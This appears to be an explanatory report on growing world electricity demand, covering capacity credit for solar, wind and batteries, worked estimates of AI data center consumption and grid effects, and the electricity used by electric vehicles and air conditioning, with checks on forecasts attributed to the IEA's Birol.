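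Grid planners therefore estimate each plant's **firm capacity**, the amount they can count on when shortages are most likely. A plant's **capacity credit** is its firm capacity as a percentage of its full capacity. To calculate it, planners simulate a power system through many years of weather and equipment failures and record how often demand exceeds supply. They add the plant to the simulation, then raise demand until shortages are as frequent as before. If a 100-megawatt solar farm allows demand to rise by 20 megawatts, its capacity credit is 20%.

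Capacity credit can differ widely from capacity factor. A gas plant that runs for only a few hundred hours a year has a very low capacity factor, but it may have a high capacity credit if it runs when supply is tightest. For 2025–26, PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, credited nuclear plants with 95% of their capacity, coal plants with 84% and efficient gas plants with 79%. It credited four-hour batteries with 59%, onshore wind with 35%, and solar with 9% to 14% depending on whether the panels turn to follow the sun. Solar's credit is low there mainly because PJM's greatest risk of shortage is in winter, often before sunrise or after sunset. It can be much higher in hot countries where demand peaks on summer afternoons.

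The credit for solar falls as a country builds more of it. Suppose demand in a hot country peaks at 100 GW at 5 p.m. and is still 90 GW at 8 p.m., after dark, and that solar panels reliably produce half their capacity at 5 p.m. The first 20 GW of panels supply 10 GW at 5 p.m., so the country needs only 90 GW of other plants and the panels' credit is 50%. The next 20 GW supply another 10 GW at 5 p.m., but the country still needs 90 GW at 8 p.m., so their credit is zero. Those panels still save fuel during the day. The credit for wind also falls as a country builds more, because calm weather can affect a whole region's wind farms at once.

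Batteries can move solar power into the evening. Fulghum and colleagues estimate that companies installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025. Charged and discharged once a day, these batteries would move about 91 TWh a year, or 14% of that year's growth in solar output. Chile and Australia installed enough to move more than half of their new solar output. In Australia, average wholesale prices in the second quarter of 2026 were about 45% lower than a year earlier. The IEA attributes the drop to strong renewable output and to batteries that reduced the need for gas at peak times.

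The credit for batteries also falls as their number grows, because they run out of charge. Four-hour batteries with a combined capacity of 10 GW can supply 10 GW through a four-hour evening peak but only 5 GW through an eight-hour one. The first batteries meet the short, sharp top of the peak. The remaining peak is lower but longer, so later batteries have to last longer to be as useful. Solar power partly offsets this by meeting afternoon demand, which leaves a shorter peak for batteries to cover.

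Neither effect solves the shortage of solar power in winter. A battery can earn money every day if it charges at noon and empties by midnight, but only once a year if it stores solar power from July for January. The IEA warns that batteries "cannot provide all the answers" where countries need flexibility across seasons. Hydropower reservoirs, gas plants and power lines to other regions are better suited to long shortages.

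Firm electricity also costs more. Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of electricity from new solar farms in 2025 at $44 per megawatt-hour. At sunny sites, solar panels with batteries that supplied power with 95% reliability cost just under $85, about twice as much. New gas plants cost $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour where gas is cheap and close to $100 in countries such as Italy and Japan, so solar with batteries can already compete in some places. Dardour and colleagues expect the cost of solar with batteries to fall by about 40% by 2035. But 95% reliability leaves 5% of demand unmet, so a country that relied on such plants would need another source of power for the worst weeks.

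Peak demand will rise too, with air conditioning alone adding about 500 GW worldwide by 2035 in the IEA's 2025 Stated Policies Scenario. The 12,000 GW would provide about 4,000 GW of firm capacity, more than a quarter of it from batteries, if we apply PJM's credits to the assumed mix and count hydropower and other renewables at half their capacity. The true figure is probably lower, because many batteries can't run at full power for four hours and the credits for solar, wind and batteries would fall as countries built so much of them.

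## Electricity demand from AI data centers

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The world's data centers used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of all electricity consumption, and the IEA expects them to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030. That growth would use only about 3% of the electricity that the 12,000 GW of new capacity could generate. But data centers strain power systems out of proportion to their total consumption because they cluster in a few places, run day and night, and take less time to build than power lines.

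### How analysts estimate the electricity use

Companies publish little about the electricity use of individual data centers, so analysts estimate it from the equipment inside. In the IEA's April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh use a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, has developed over two decades. They begin with the number of servers (computers that do work for other computers over a network) that manufacturers ship each year. They add up several years of shipments and subtract the servers that have worn out to estimate the number in use. AI servers also contain accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), which are chips that perform many calculations at once.

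The next step is the power that each server draws. An idle server still uses some electricity, so the average depends on its idle power, its maximum power and its utilization, the share of its computing capacity that is in use:

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilization

Analysts then add the electricity used by storage drives and network equipment, and multiply the sum by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses, the building uses another half kilowatt-hour for cooling, power conversion and lighting. The average in 2025 was 1.13 for "hyperscale" data centers, the huge ones that companies such as Google and Microsoft run, and 1.89 for the data centers that ordinary companies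 run for themselves.

An AI campus might have 5,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, each rack a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. According to Spencer and Singh, each rack has 72 GPUs and a total power of 130 kW, which includes its other processors and network equipment.

1. The campus has 5,000 × 72 = 360,000 GPUs.
2. At full power, the racks draw 5,000 × 130 kW = 650 megawatts (MW).
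3. Suppose that an idle rack draws 26 kW and that average utilization is 60%. Each rack then averages 26 + (130 − 26) × 0.6 = 88.4 kW, and all of them together average 442 MW.
4. With a PUE of 1.13, the whole campus averages about 500 MW.
5. Over a year, 0.5 GW × 8.76 = about 4.4 TWh.

About 365,000 American homes use that much. The idle power and utilization figures are invented. Companies rarely publish either, which is one reason estimates differ. The campus would use 3.3 TWh a year at 40% utilization and 5.4 TWh at 80%.

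The campus would also need a grid connection of at least 735 MW (650 × 1.13) to run at full power. Spencer and Singh estimate that advanced AI data centers cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so the campus would cost roughly $29 billion to $37 billion, most of it probably for the computers. It would still be toward the small end of the 21 US AI campuses they followed by satellite, which have planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW.

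Spencer and Singh count 114 GW of installed data center capacity worldwide in 2025, with a capacity factor of 48%, calculated here from the electricity that data centers use rather than generate. The campus in the example has a capacity factor of 68%. The world average is lower, probably because conventional servers are idle more of the time and operators keep spare equipment.

### The IEA's figures for 2030 and 2035

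The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario of the World Energy Outlook 2026, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reported that AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase.

The April report is more detailed and gives nearly the same total, with data centers using 945 TWh in 2030 in its central case. Those that specialize in AI use 465 TWh, more than three times as much as in 2025. They account for a little over two-thirds of the increase, close to the three-quarters in the November edition, but only about half of the total in 2030. The rest goes to data centers that mostly do older kinds of work, such as hosting websites, storing files and running company software.

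AI's share of the growth in data center electricity demand also depends on what counts as AI. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of the agency's first report on the subject in April 2025, attributes almost half of the projected growth between 2024 and 2030 to servers with accelerators. Conventional servers account for about 20%, cooling and other infrastructure for another 20%, and storage and network equipment for about 10%. An AI facility contains all of these, so counting whole facilities gives AI a larger share than counting only its specialized servers.

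The April 2026 report also has three other cases:

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Growth in line with industry forecasts and known shortages | 945 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and manufacturers overcome shortages | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| High Efficiency | Same use of AI as the Base Case, with more efficient models and equipment | 868 | 1,013 |
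| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | 833 | 942 |

The cases are fairly close in 2030 but far apart in 2035. Forecasts of server shipments cover only about five years, so beyond 2030 the IEA has to rely much more on assumptions, and it labels the 2035 figures exploratory. If the November figure of about 1,000 TWh isn't heavily rounded, it is closer to April's Lift-Off Case than to the Base Case.

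In April 2025, the IEA's Headwinds Case, the low end of its range, had data center demand leveling off at around 700 TWh. A year later, the same case projected 942 TWh in 2035, almost twice as much as in 2025. Spencer and Singh describe the case as largely unchanged, except that it splits off from the Base Case somewhat later, but its 2035 figure is about a third higher.

### Comparison with 12,000 GW

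Using 1,000 TWh a year means drawing an average of 114 GW (1,000 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours), or about 1% of 12,000 GW. The increase from 485 TWh is 515 TWh, which averages about 59 GW, or about 0.5% of 12,000 GW.

But those percentages compare continuous power with capacity. At the average capacity factor of 18% estimated earlier for the 12,000 GW, supplying another 59 GW of continuous power would take about 330 GW of new capacity. The same calculation for 2035, the last year of Birol's forecast, gives about 450 GW in the Base Case, 290 GW in the Headwinds Case and 730 GW in the Lift-Off Case.

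Data centers would therefore need between 2% and 6% of the 12,000 GW, so the forecast would still be above 11,000 GW if they stopped growing today. Birol was right to name them as a cause of growth in electricity demand, since they account for slightly less than 10% of that growth to 2030, but AI is far from the main reason for the 12,000 GW.

### Northern Virginia, Ireland and Texas

Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but as much as 20% to 30% in the places where they cluster. Spencer and Singh define a cluster as at least 500 MW of data centers within a 100 km radius, and estimate that clusters hold around 60% of the world's data center capacity. Developers choose these places because they have customers, fast network connections, power and tax breaks. If developers complete everything they have announced, the clusters' share of capacity will rise to more than 70%.

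The largest cluster of data centers is in Northern Virginia, outside Washington, DC. The Electric Power Research Institute, which US power companies fund, estimated that data centers used about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023. Nearly all of the new data centers planned for Northern Virginia are in or next to the existing cluster.

Because data centers are clustered, one fault can also affect many of them at once. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused a brief voltage disturbance, and about 60 data centers switched to backup power. Within seconds, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. A sudden drop in demand is dangerous because power plants then produce more than customers use, and operators have to cut output quickly to keep the grid stable.

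Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. They used only about 7 TWh that year, less than 2% of what data centers used worldwide, but most of them are around Dublin. EirGrid, the grid operator, responded by accepting almost no new data centers in the Dublin area for several years.

Texas is at an earlier stage, with developers mostly starting new clusters near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin and in rural areas close to energy supplies. Record demand on the main Texas grid is 85 GW, so the campus in the example could add almost 1%.

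Electricity demand from electric cars will grow too, but it will be spread across millions of drivers who buy them at different times and places, while a large data center adds its demand in one place all at once. Developers can finish a data center in two or three years, but a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. So some developers, mostly in the United States, plan to generate their own power from gas. Spencer and Singh think 15 to 27 GW of gas plants at data centers could be running by 2030. A data center that generates its own power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep running when a generator fails or demand jumps.

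A developer would need about 3,850 MW of solar panels to generate as much electricity as the example campus uses in a year, at the 13% capacity factor used earlier (500 ÷ 0.13). In a sunny part of Texas, perhaps half as many would be enough. The campus would still need 500 MW after sunset. Technology companies have signed contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of what all data centers use, but a contract doesn't determine which plants run at a given hour, and gas and coal plants often supply the actual electricity.

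AI data centers also change their demand more abruptly than other large customers. While training an AI model, thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Power use at some AI data centers has swung by tens of megawatts, around half of their capacity, in less than a second. Unless batteries or other equipment absorb these swings, they can damage machinery and disturb the voltage for neighboring customers. Spencer and Singh expect data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

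### Why forecasts disagree

Analysts disagree even about how much electricity data centers have already used. Estimates of their share of world electricity in 2022 ranged from 0.9% to 1.3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025). For the United States in 2023, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 176 TWh and the IEA 154 TWh, although the IEA uses the laboratory's method.

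The two organizations differ more about the future. In December 2024, LBNL projected that US data centers would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, depending mainly on how many GPUs manufacturers ship and how intensively companies run them. The IEA's Base Case puts their use at 224 TWh in 2025 and 426 TWh in 2030. Assuming steady percentage growth between those years, they would use about 330 TWh in 2028, near the bottom of LBNL's range.

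The research company Gartner's forecast is closer to the IEA's. In November 2025, Gartner predicted that electricity use by the world's data centers would rise from 448 TWh in 2025 to 980 TWh in 2030. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasts were independent, because the IEA's model uses Gartner's data on past server shipments, among other sources.

Grid operators tend to forecast much faster growth than the IEA. At the start of 2025, PJM, whose territory includes Northern Virginia, forecast that its peak demand would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers causing 30 GW of the rise. Data centers run fairly steadily, so 30 GW at the peak probably means about 25 GW on average. The IEA's Base Case has average demand from data centers rising by about 28 GW in the whole United States over the same six years. Both forecasts could be right only if nearly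 all the new data centers were in PJM's territory and almost none were in Texas.

One reason for the gap is that grid operators rely heavily on what developers tell power companies they will need, and developers request connections for far more capacity than they will build. In December 2024, large customers waiting to connect to Texas's main grid, which is run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had requested 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centers. The total was 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026, almost three times the grid's record demand.

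Spencer and Singh warn that some requests may be speculative. A request costs little compared with a data center, and a place in line is valuable, so some developers apply before they have customers or financing. Others file the same project in several places. For example, a developer planning one 1 GW campus might apply to power companies in Texas, Ohio and Virginia and build wherever it can get power first. The three companies would then expect a total of 3 GW of demand. Applications are often confidential, so power companies have difficulty finding duplicates, and nobody has a reliable count of them. A 2025 Texas law requires large customers to disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state.

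Developers also ask for bigger connections than they will use, because they fill a data center with servers gradually and want room to expand. ERCOT found in 2025 that data centers were drawing only about half of the power they had requested, so it prepared a lower forecast. In the example of the three applications, 3 GW of requests might therefore become 0.5 GW of demand.

About 140 proposed data centers in Britain could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. In Alberta, Canada, developers requested 16 GW, also more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

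By early 2026, data center developers had requested about 160 GW of power in Texas alone. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and manufacturers can produce enough of it for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Filling all of the Texas data centers with AI servers would take the world's entire output of this memory for five or six years. It would cost $6.4 trillion to $8 trillion, while the IEA's forecast implies that companies will invest $3.9 trillion in data centers worldwide from 2026 to 2030.

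Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the memory shortage could last until at least late 2027. This makes very fast growth before 2028 unlikely, however many data centers developers announce. The shortage is little guide to growth by 2035, because manufacturers could have built many more factories by then.

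The IEA's forecasts are therefore a better guide to total demand than connection requests are. But they could still be too low, since the agency depends on industry forecasts of shipments, and manufacturers may expand faster than those forecasts assume. A local power company also can't rely on the IEA's world total alone, because it has to judge whether a particular campus will open in its area. Building too much or too little capacity would be expensive.

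### Efficiency and growth in use

The energy AI companies need for a simple task has recently fallen by a factor of at least ten each year, according to Spencer and Singh. Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. (A watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour.) Some of the savings came from better chips, which do about 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year. Software has improved faster. For example, researchers have found ways to get the same performance from smaller models, and operators now process many requests together.

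Ten billion text requests a day would use about 3.6 TWh a year at 1 Wh each, which is a high estimate. That is less than 1% of what data centers use now, so ordinary chatbot questions can't explain the growth in electricity demand.

The IEA estimates that a short text answer from a medium-sized model takes about 0.05 Wh for the GPUs, while a task for an AI agent that reasons at length takes about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much. An agent plans its own steps and uses other software, so it may run the model many times to finish one task. Ten billion such tasks a day would use more than 180 TWh a year, which is more than all AI-focused data centers used in 2025. These estimates are for particular open models and would differ for others, but they show how a change in what people do with AI can cancel out years of efficiency gains.

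Demand for AI seems to have grown faster than its energy efficiency in 2025. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity than in 2024, even though each comparable task used perhaps a tenth as much. If they had run only comparable tasks, they would have had to run about fifteen times as many (1.5 ÷ 0.1). The number of active users at major AI companies only tripled, so the rest of the growth probably came from people using AI more often and for harder tasks, and from companies training larger models.

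Efficiency can cause some of this growth, because people often do more of a task when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. But efficiency still reduces electricity use when people don't want much more of a service. In the IEA's High Efficiency Case, which assumes the same use of AI as the Base Case, data centers use 15% less electricity in 2035.

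Better cooling won't help as much as it used to. Spencer and Singh expect the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) to fall from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030, which would save about 65 TWh a year by then. But the largest companies are already at 1.13, and PUE can't go below 1.

### Earlier forecasts that were too high

In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that half of the US electricity supply could be powering computers and the internet within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory soon showed that Huber and Mills had greatly overestimated how much electricity the equipment used. Jonathan Koomey, one of those researchers, later estimated that data centers used only about 2% of US electricity in 2010.

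In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country's data centers had used 61 TWh in 2006 and would use more than 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Koomey estimated that they used 67 to 86 TWh in 2010. The 2008 recession slowed server purchases, and companies learned to run several programs on one server, so they needed fewer machines. In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected in their middle scenario that data centers worldwide would use almost 3,000 TWh in 2030, about three times what the IEA now expects.

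Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in Science in 2020 that computing in the world's data centers grew by about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. Companies had moved much of their work from small, inefficient server rooms to large data centers that had better cooling and used more of their servers' capacity.

Some later forecasts assumed that data centers' electricity use would stay nearly flat, and they were too low. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that US data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than in 2014. It later estimated that they used 176 TWh in 2023. The increase was partly due to companies installing large numbers of AI servers.

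AI could still repeat the earlier pattern. Software is improving much faster than it did in the 2010s, and companies may find that small models are good enough for most work. Investors could also lose patience. AI companies borrowed about $200 billion in 2025. From October of that year, the market value of the big technology companies stopped rising, and some smaller data center companies lost almost all of their recent gains. If revenue disappoints, companies could cancel data centers they have announced but not built.

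But several things are different this time. Companies could save electricity by moving out of inefficient server rooms only once, and many have already done so. AI racks are also using more power even as they become more efficient, from about 13 kW in 2020 to 130 kW for Blackwell and 600 kW for a model that Nvidia has announced. And much of the growth is already under way. Electricity use by data centers rose by 17% in 2025, about as fast as the IEA had projected, and the largest technology companies planned to spend 75% more on new equipment and buildings in 2026 than in 2025. Companies that have paid for expensive servers will probably run them even if AI earns less than they hoped, so a financial crash would reduce electricity use in 2035 much more than in 2027.

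## Electricity demand from electric vehicles and air conditioning

If the IEA's main projections are right, electric vehicles will add about 1,250 TWh to the world's annual electricity use by 2035 and air conditioning about 1,700 TWh, compared with about 700 TWh for data centers. At the average capacity factor of 18% estimated earlier, electric vehicles would need about 800 GW of new capacity and air conditioning about 1,100 GW, together about 16% of Birol's 12,000 GW.

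Those yearly averages don't show when people use electricity. A data center runs day and night, while most drivers can choose when to charge, and most people turn on their air conditioners during the same hot hours. Two countries that use the same amount of electricity for cars and cooling could therefore need very different numbers of power plants.

### Birol's sales figures

Birol told The Guardian that electric vehicles made up about 5% of car sales five years ago and would make up a third this year, according to *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief*. In May, the IEA's own *Global EV Outlook 2026* forecast a lower share for this year of 28%, or 23 million cars, up from 25% in 2025. The report's figures include plug-in hybrids, which have both a gasoline engine and a battery that can charge from the grid.

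The forecast had risen only to 29% in the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026), which covers sales through June. Electric cars made up 24% of worldwide sales in the first half of the year, or about 9.2 million cars. They would have to make up about 34% of sales in the second half to reach 29% for the full year, and about 42% to reach a third. Birol may therefore have been quoting the share for recent months, or the forecast for Europe, where the IEA expects one in three new cars to be electric this year.

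Birol's starting point of 5% is also slightly off, because it fits 2020 better than 2021. The IEA reports that electric car sales rose by about 3.5 million in each of the five years to 2025, when they reached 21 million. Subtracting those increases gives sales of about 3.5 million in 2020 and 7 million in 2021, or about 5% and 9% of a market of roughly 75 million cars a year.

His claim that sales outside China rose by 60% over nine months is harder to reconcile with the data. Drivers outside China bought roughly 8 million electric cars in 2025. The IEA expects world sales to grow by around 10% in 2026, or about 2 million cars, and Chinese sales to stay level, which implies growth of only about 25% outside China. From March to June, sales in Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea and Vietnam were roughly double those in the same months of 2025. In Europe, a much bigger market, sales grew by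 close to 30% in the first quarter, and in the United States they fell.

Perhaps sales jumped after June, or Birol was comparing the latest month with the start of the year. Counting exports instead of sales would also exaggerate the growth. China's exports of electric cars more than doubled in the first half of 2026. But over 1 million of the cars it exported in the previous 18 months have not yet been recorded as sales in other countries, and cars use almost no electricity until someone drives them.

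### How much electricity the cars use

A typical electric car might travel 13,000 km a year and use 0.18 kWh per km, which comes to 2,340 kWh. Charging wastes about a tenth of the electricity, so the car takes about 2,600 kWh from the grid. An American who drives a large car 20,000 km a year might need 4,500 kWh a year.

If 100 million electric cars each used 2,600 kWh a year, they would use 260 TWh in total, equal to 0.9% of the world's electricity consumption in 2025. The example AI campus in the previous section uses as much electricity as 1.7 million of these cars.

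The difference between Birol's figure of a third of new car sales being electric and the IEA's 29% is about 3.3 million cars. They would use less than 9 TWh a year, or 0.03% of world electricity consumption. A single year's sales matter little because people keep cars for a long time. Only about 5% of the cars on the world's roads are electric, although a quarter of new ones are.

The IEA's projections for the whole fleet give a similar figure per vehicle:

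| | 2025 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles in use, without two- and three-wheelers | nearly 80 million | up to 510 million |
| Share of new cars | 25% | around 50% |
| Share of new trucks | 9% | at least 20% |
| Electricity use | about 250 TWh | more than 1,500 TWh |

The figure of nearly 80 million comes from a press release that pv magazine Australia reprinted in May 2026, and the 250 TWh figure comes from the IEA's statement that consumption will grow about sixfold. Dividing electricity by vehicles gives about 3,100 kWh per vehicle in 2025 and 2,900 kWh in 2035. These averages are a little higher than a typical car's consumption because the totals include buses and trucks.

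The figure of 510 million electric vehicles may be high. If the world car market grows from 80 million to 90 million a year by 2035 and the electric share rises steadily from 29% to 50%, drivers would buy about 340 million electric cars over the decade. That would bring the fleet to about 420 million even if nobody scrapped one. Vans, trucks and buses would add some more. At 2,900 kWh each, 420 million vehicles would use about 1,200 TWh. The IEA may assume a larger market or a faster rise in the electric share in the middle of the decade, and it describes 510 million as an upper figure.

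Even 1,500 TWh would add only about 4% to the world's electricity demand in 2035. Electric vehicles would raise demand by more than 10% in Europe but by less than 6% in China. China will have far more electric cars, but its factories use so much electricity that the cars raise demand by a smaller percentage.

Much of this growth looks fairly safe. In China, 70% of the battery electric cars sold in 2025 were cheaper than the average conventional car, and in Thailand battery electric and conventional cars have cost about the same for two years. The oil shock has made electric cars more attractive. At April's oil prices, a driver's fuel savings from using an electric car in the European Union were 35% larger than in 2025. Policy is the bigger risk. US electric car sales dropped at the end of 2025 when tax credits expired, and electric cars made up just under 10% of the American market for the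 year.

### Trucks and oil

An electric heavy truck that uses about 1.3 kWh per kilometer and drives 80,000 km a year needs about 104,000 kWh annually, as much as 40 electric cars. Chinese companies bought more than 200,000 electric heavy trucks in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. If each truck drives that distance, together they use about as much electricity as 8 million cars.

Electric trucks still cost two to three times as much to buy as diesel trucks. In China, however, they can already compete on lifetime cost because they cost less to power and maintain. The IEA expects the same in Europe by 2030. Electric trucks are still rare outside China. Under current policies, China would continue to lead, with electric models making up 60% of its truck sales in 2035.

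The IEA estimates that electric vehicles displaced 1.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2025 and will displace around 5 million in 2030, with China accounting for more than half of both figures. Displaced oil is the oil that the vehicles' owners would have burned in conventional vehicles. World oil demand can still rise if airlines, chemical plants or other drivers use more.

A simple calculation gives a figure close to the IEA's estimate for 2025. A gasoline car that uses 7 liters per 100 km and travels 13,000 km a year burns 910 liters. Replacing 100 million such cars would save 91 billion liters a year, or about 1.6 million barrels a day. The IEA's estimate is slightly higher for fewer vehicles, probably because buses, taxis and trucks travel much farther than private cars.

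Electric trucks alone would displace 1 million barrels of diesel a day in 2035 under current policies. That much diesel contains about 580 TWh of energy a year. Electric trucks need somewhat less than half as much energy as diesel trucks for the same work, so they would use around 250 TWh of electricity a year, or a sixth of the IEA's total for all electric vehicles.

### When drivers charge

The same amount of electric car charging can require new power plants at one time of day but not at another. In a hypothetical country with 10 million electric cars, demand from everything else peaks at 60 GW at 7 p.m. and falls to 35 GW after midnight. Each car needs about 7 kWh a day, for a total of about 70 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

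If drivers plug in when they get home and do 70% of their charging between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m., they add about 12 GW to the evening peak, and the country needs enough plants to supply 72 GW. If they instead spread all their charging evenly between midnight and 6 a.m., they also add about 12 GW, but total demand during those hours is only 47 GW. The plants that supply the evening peak can easily meet that demand, although some will burn more fuel.

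Midday is often a better time than midnight to charge electric vehicles in a country with many solar panels. Drivers who charge at work between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. can use solar power that grid operators might otherwise have to curtail. But daytime charging requires chargers in parking lots as well as in home garages.

A cheap night rate alone can create a new peak in demand. A common home charger draws 7 kW and supplies a day's driving in about an hour. If all 10 million drivers set a timer for midnight, the cars would draw 70 GW at once and raise total demand to 105 GW, far above the old peak. Smart charging avoids this. Each driver sets a time by which the car must be ready, and software staggers the charging through the night.

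Staggering charging also protects the local grid. Even if a country has plenty of power plants, the transformer on one street may be too small for every household to charge a car at once. Very fast chargers concentrate demand even more. Fewer than 5% of electric cars can now charge at more than 250 kW, but their sales are growing, and truck makers want chargers of a megawatt or more. A highway stop with 20 one-megawatt chargers could draw as much power as a small town. Truck drivers on a short break can't delay charging until demand falls, but trucks that return to a depot every evening can charge slowly overnight.

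Electric cars can also feed electricity back to the grid (vehicle-to-grid). If the 510 million electric vehicles projected for 2035 had average batteries of 40 kWh, they would hold about 20,000 GWh, some 80 times the capacity of the grid batteries installed in 2025. If one owner in 20 supplied 5 kW during the evening peak, they would provide almost 130 GW. The first commercial offers to private owners appeared in 2025, but few cars can do it yet and the rules differ by country. Delaying charging is easier and solves most of the problem that the cars themselves create.

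### Income, heat and efficiency

Air conditioners used about 2,900 TWh of electricity in 2025, more than the European Union's total electricity use, according to the IEA's *Cooling a hotter world* (2026). Consumption has grown by 50% since 2015. The 2025 figure excludes cooling in data centers, which used another 80 TWh.

The electricity that air conditioners use depends on how many there are, how much heat each one removes and how efficiently it does so:

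electricity use = number of units × heat removed per unit ÷ efficiency

Income mainly affects the number of air conditioners. Citing the IEA's new Outlook, Winer (2026) reports in *For the first time in history, cooling buildings is overtaking heating them* that about 80% of the world's people live in places that need cooling for at least part of the year, but only around 40% of households have an air conditioner. Ownership is around 90% in Australia, Japan and the United States, and below 20% in India and Indonesia, where the need is greater. A family must be able to afford both the machine and the monthly electricity.

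Heat affects both how many air conditioners people buy and how long they run them. *What happens when 90% of Europe has air con?* (Rosenow, 2026) cites ownership of only 6% in Germany and 4% in the UK. Both countries are rich, so the main reason for low ownership is their cool summers. In Spain, which is poorer but hotter than Germany, ownership is around 40%. London and Paris now have about twice as many days above 30°C as in 2000, so northern Europeans may soon buy many more air conditioners.

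Analysts measure the need for cooling in cooling degree days. They add up, over a year, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds a threshold, such as 18°C. With that threshold, a day that averages 30°C adds 12 to the total. China and Europe had 25% more cooling degree days in 2024 than in 2020, and Japan and South Korea had almost 50% more. A difference between two single years reflects weather more than climate, but the number is also rising over the long term.

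Weather can also slow the growth of electricity demand. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* partly attributes India's slower growth that year to an early and strong monsoon.

The best air conditioners on the market are up to four times as efficient as the worst and more than twice as efficient as the average unit sold. The average unit sold in 2024 was only around 20% more efficient than the average a decade earlier, so it used about 17% less electricity for the same cooling (1 − 1/1.2).

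### The number of air conditioners, and India

Manufacturers shipped 200 million air conditioners in 2024. If a unit lasts about 12 years, and shipments averaged around 170 million a year over that time, people now own about 2 billion. In *The Future of Cooling* (2018), the IEA counted 1.6 billion and projected 5.6 billion by 2050. Factory capacity won't limit this growth, since China makes around 170 million units a year and could make about 300 million.

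Fewer than one in five households in emerging and developing economies other than China now own an air conditioner. The IEA expects the share to reach 32% by 2035 and 45% by 2050, Winer reports. Those countries have more than a billion households, so well over 100 million more would have air conditioning by 2035. The projection is the same in all of the agency's scenarios, so it depends less on energy policy than most figures in the Outlook do, but it still depends on incomes rising as the IEA assumes.

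India has roughly 320 million households. If 15% have an air conditioner now and the share rises to 32% in 2035, the average the IEA projects for the whole group of countries, about 60 million more households would have one, allowing for population growth.

A common bedroom air conditioner removes 5 kW of heat. If it moves 3.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity, it draws about 1.5 kW. Running it for the equivalent of 700 hours a year at full power takes about 1,050 kWh, less than half of what an electric car uses. On a very hot evening, perhaps 60% of the new air conditioners would be on at once. The table compares these air conditioners with ones that are twice as efficient.

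| 60 million new air conditioners in India | Ordinary units | Twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one unit | 1.5 kW | 0.75 kW |
| Electricity use | 63 TWh a year | 32 TWh a year |
| Average demand over the year | 7 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Demand on a very hot evening | 54 GW | 27 GW |

India uses about 1,700 TWh of electricity a year, so the ordinary units would raise its yearly consumption by less than 4%. But its peak demand was about 250 GW in 2024, and the units would raise that by more than 20%. The effect could be larger, because many families will buy a second unit, and shops and offices will buy them too.

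The Indian government has tightened its efficiency requirements for air conditioners every two to four years since 2009. The average unit sold in India today is around 30% more efficient than the highest standard of a decade ago. But India's minimum requirement is still about half as strict as Japan's, so the outcome in the second column of the table is technically possible. The main obstacle is the higher price of efficient units, which matters most to families buying their first one.

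### What it means for cooling to overtake heating

The IEA announced in November that the world's need for cooling in buildings is overtaking its need for heating for the first time in history. Evans reports that this will happen in 2026, and that cooling will account for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade. Both statements are about useful energy, meaning the heat that air conditioners remove from buildings and the heat that boilers, stoves and heaters add, not the amount of electricity and fuel that people buy.

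The distinction between useful and final energy matters because air conditioners move heat, while most heating systems generate it. An air conditioner can remove 5 kWh of heat with 1.5 kWh of electricity. A gas boiler needs about 5.6 kWh of gas to supply 5 kWh of heat, so it uses almost four times as much final energy for the same amount of useful energy.

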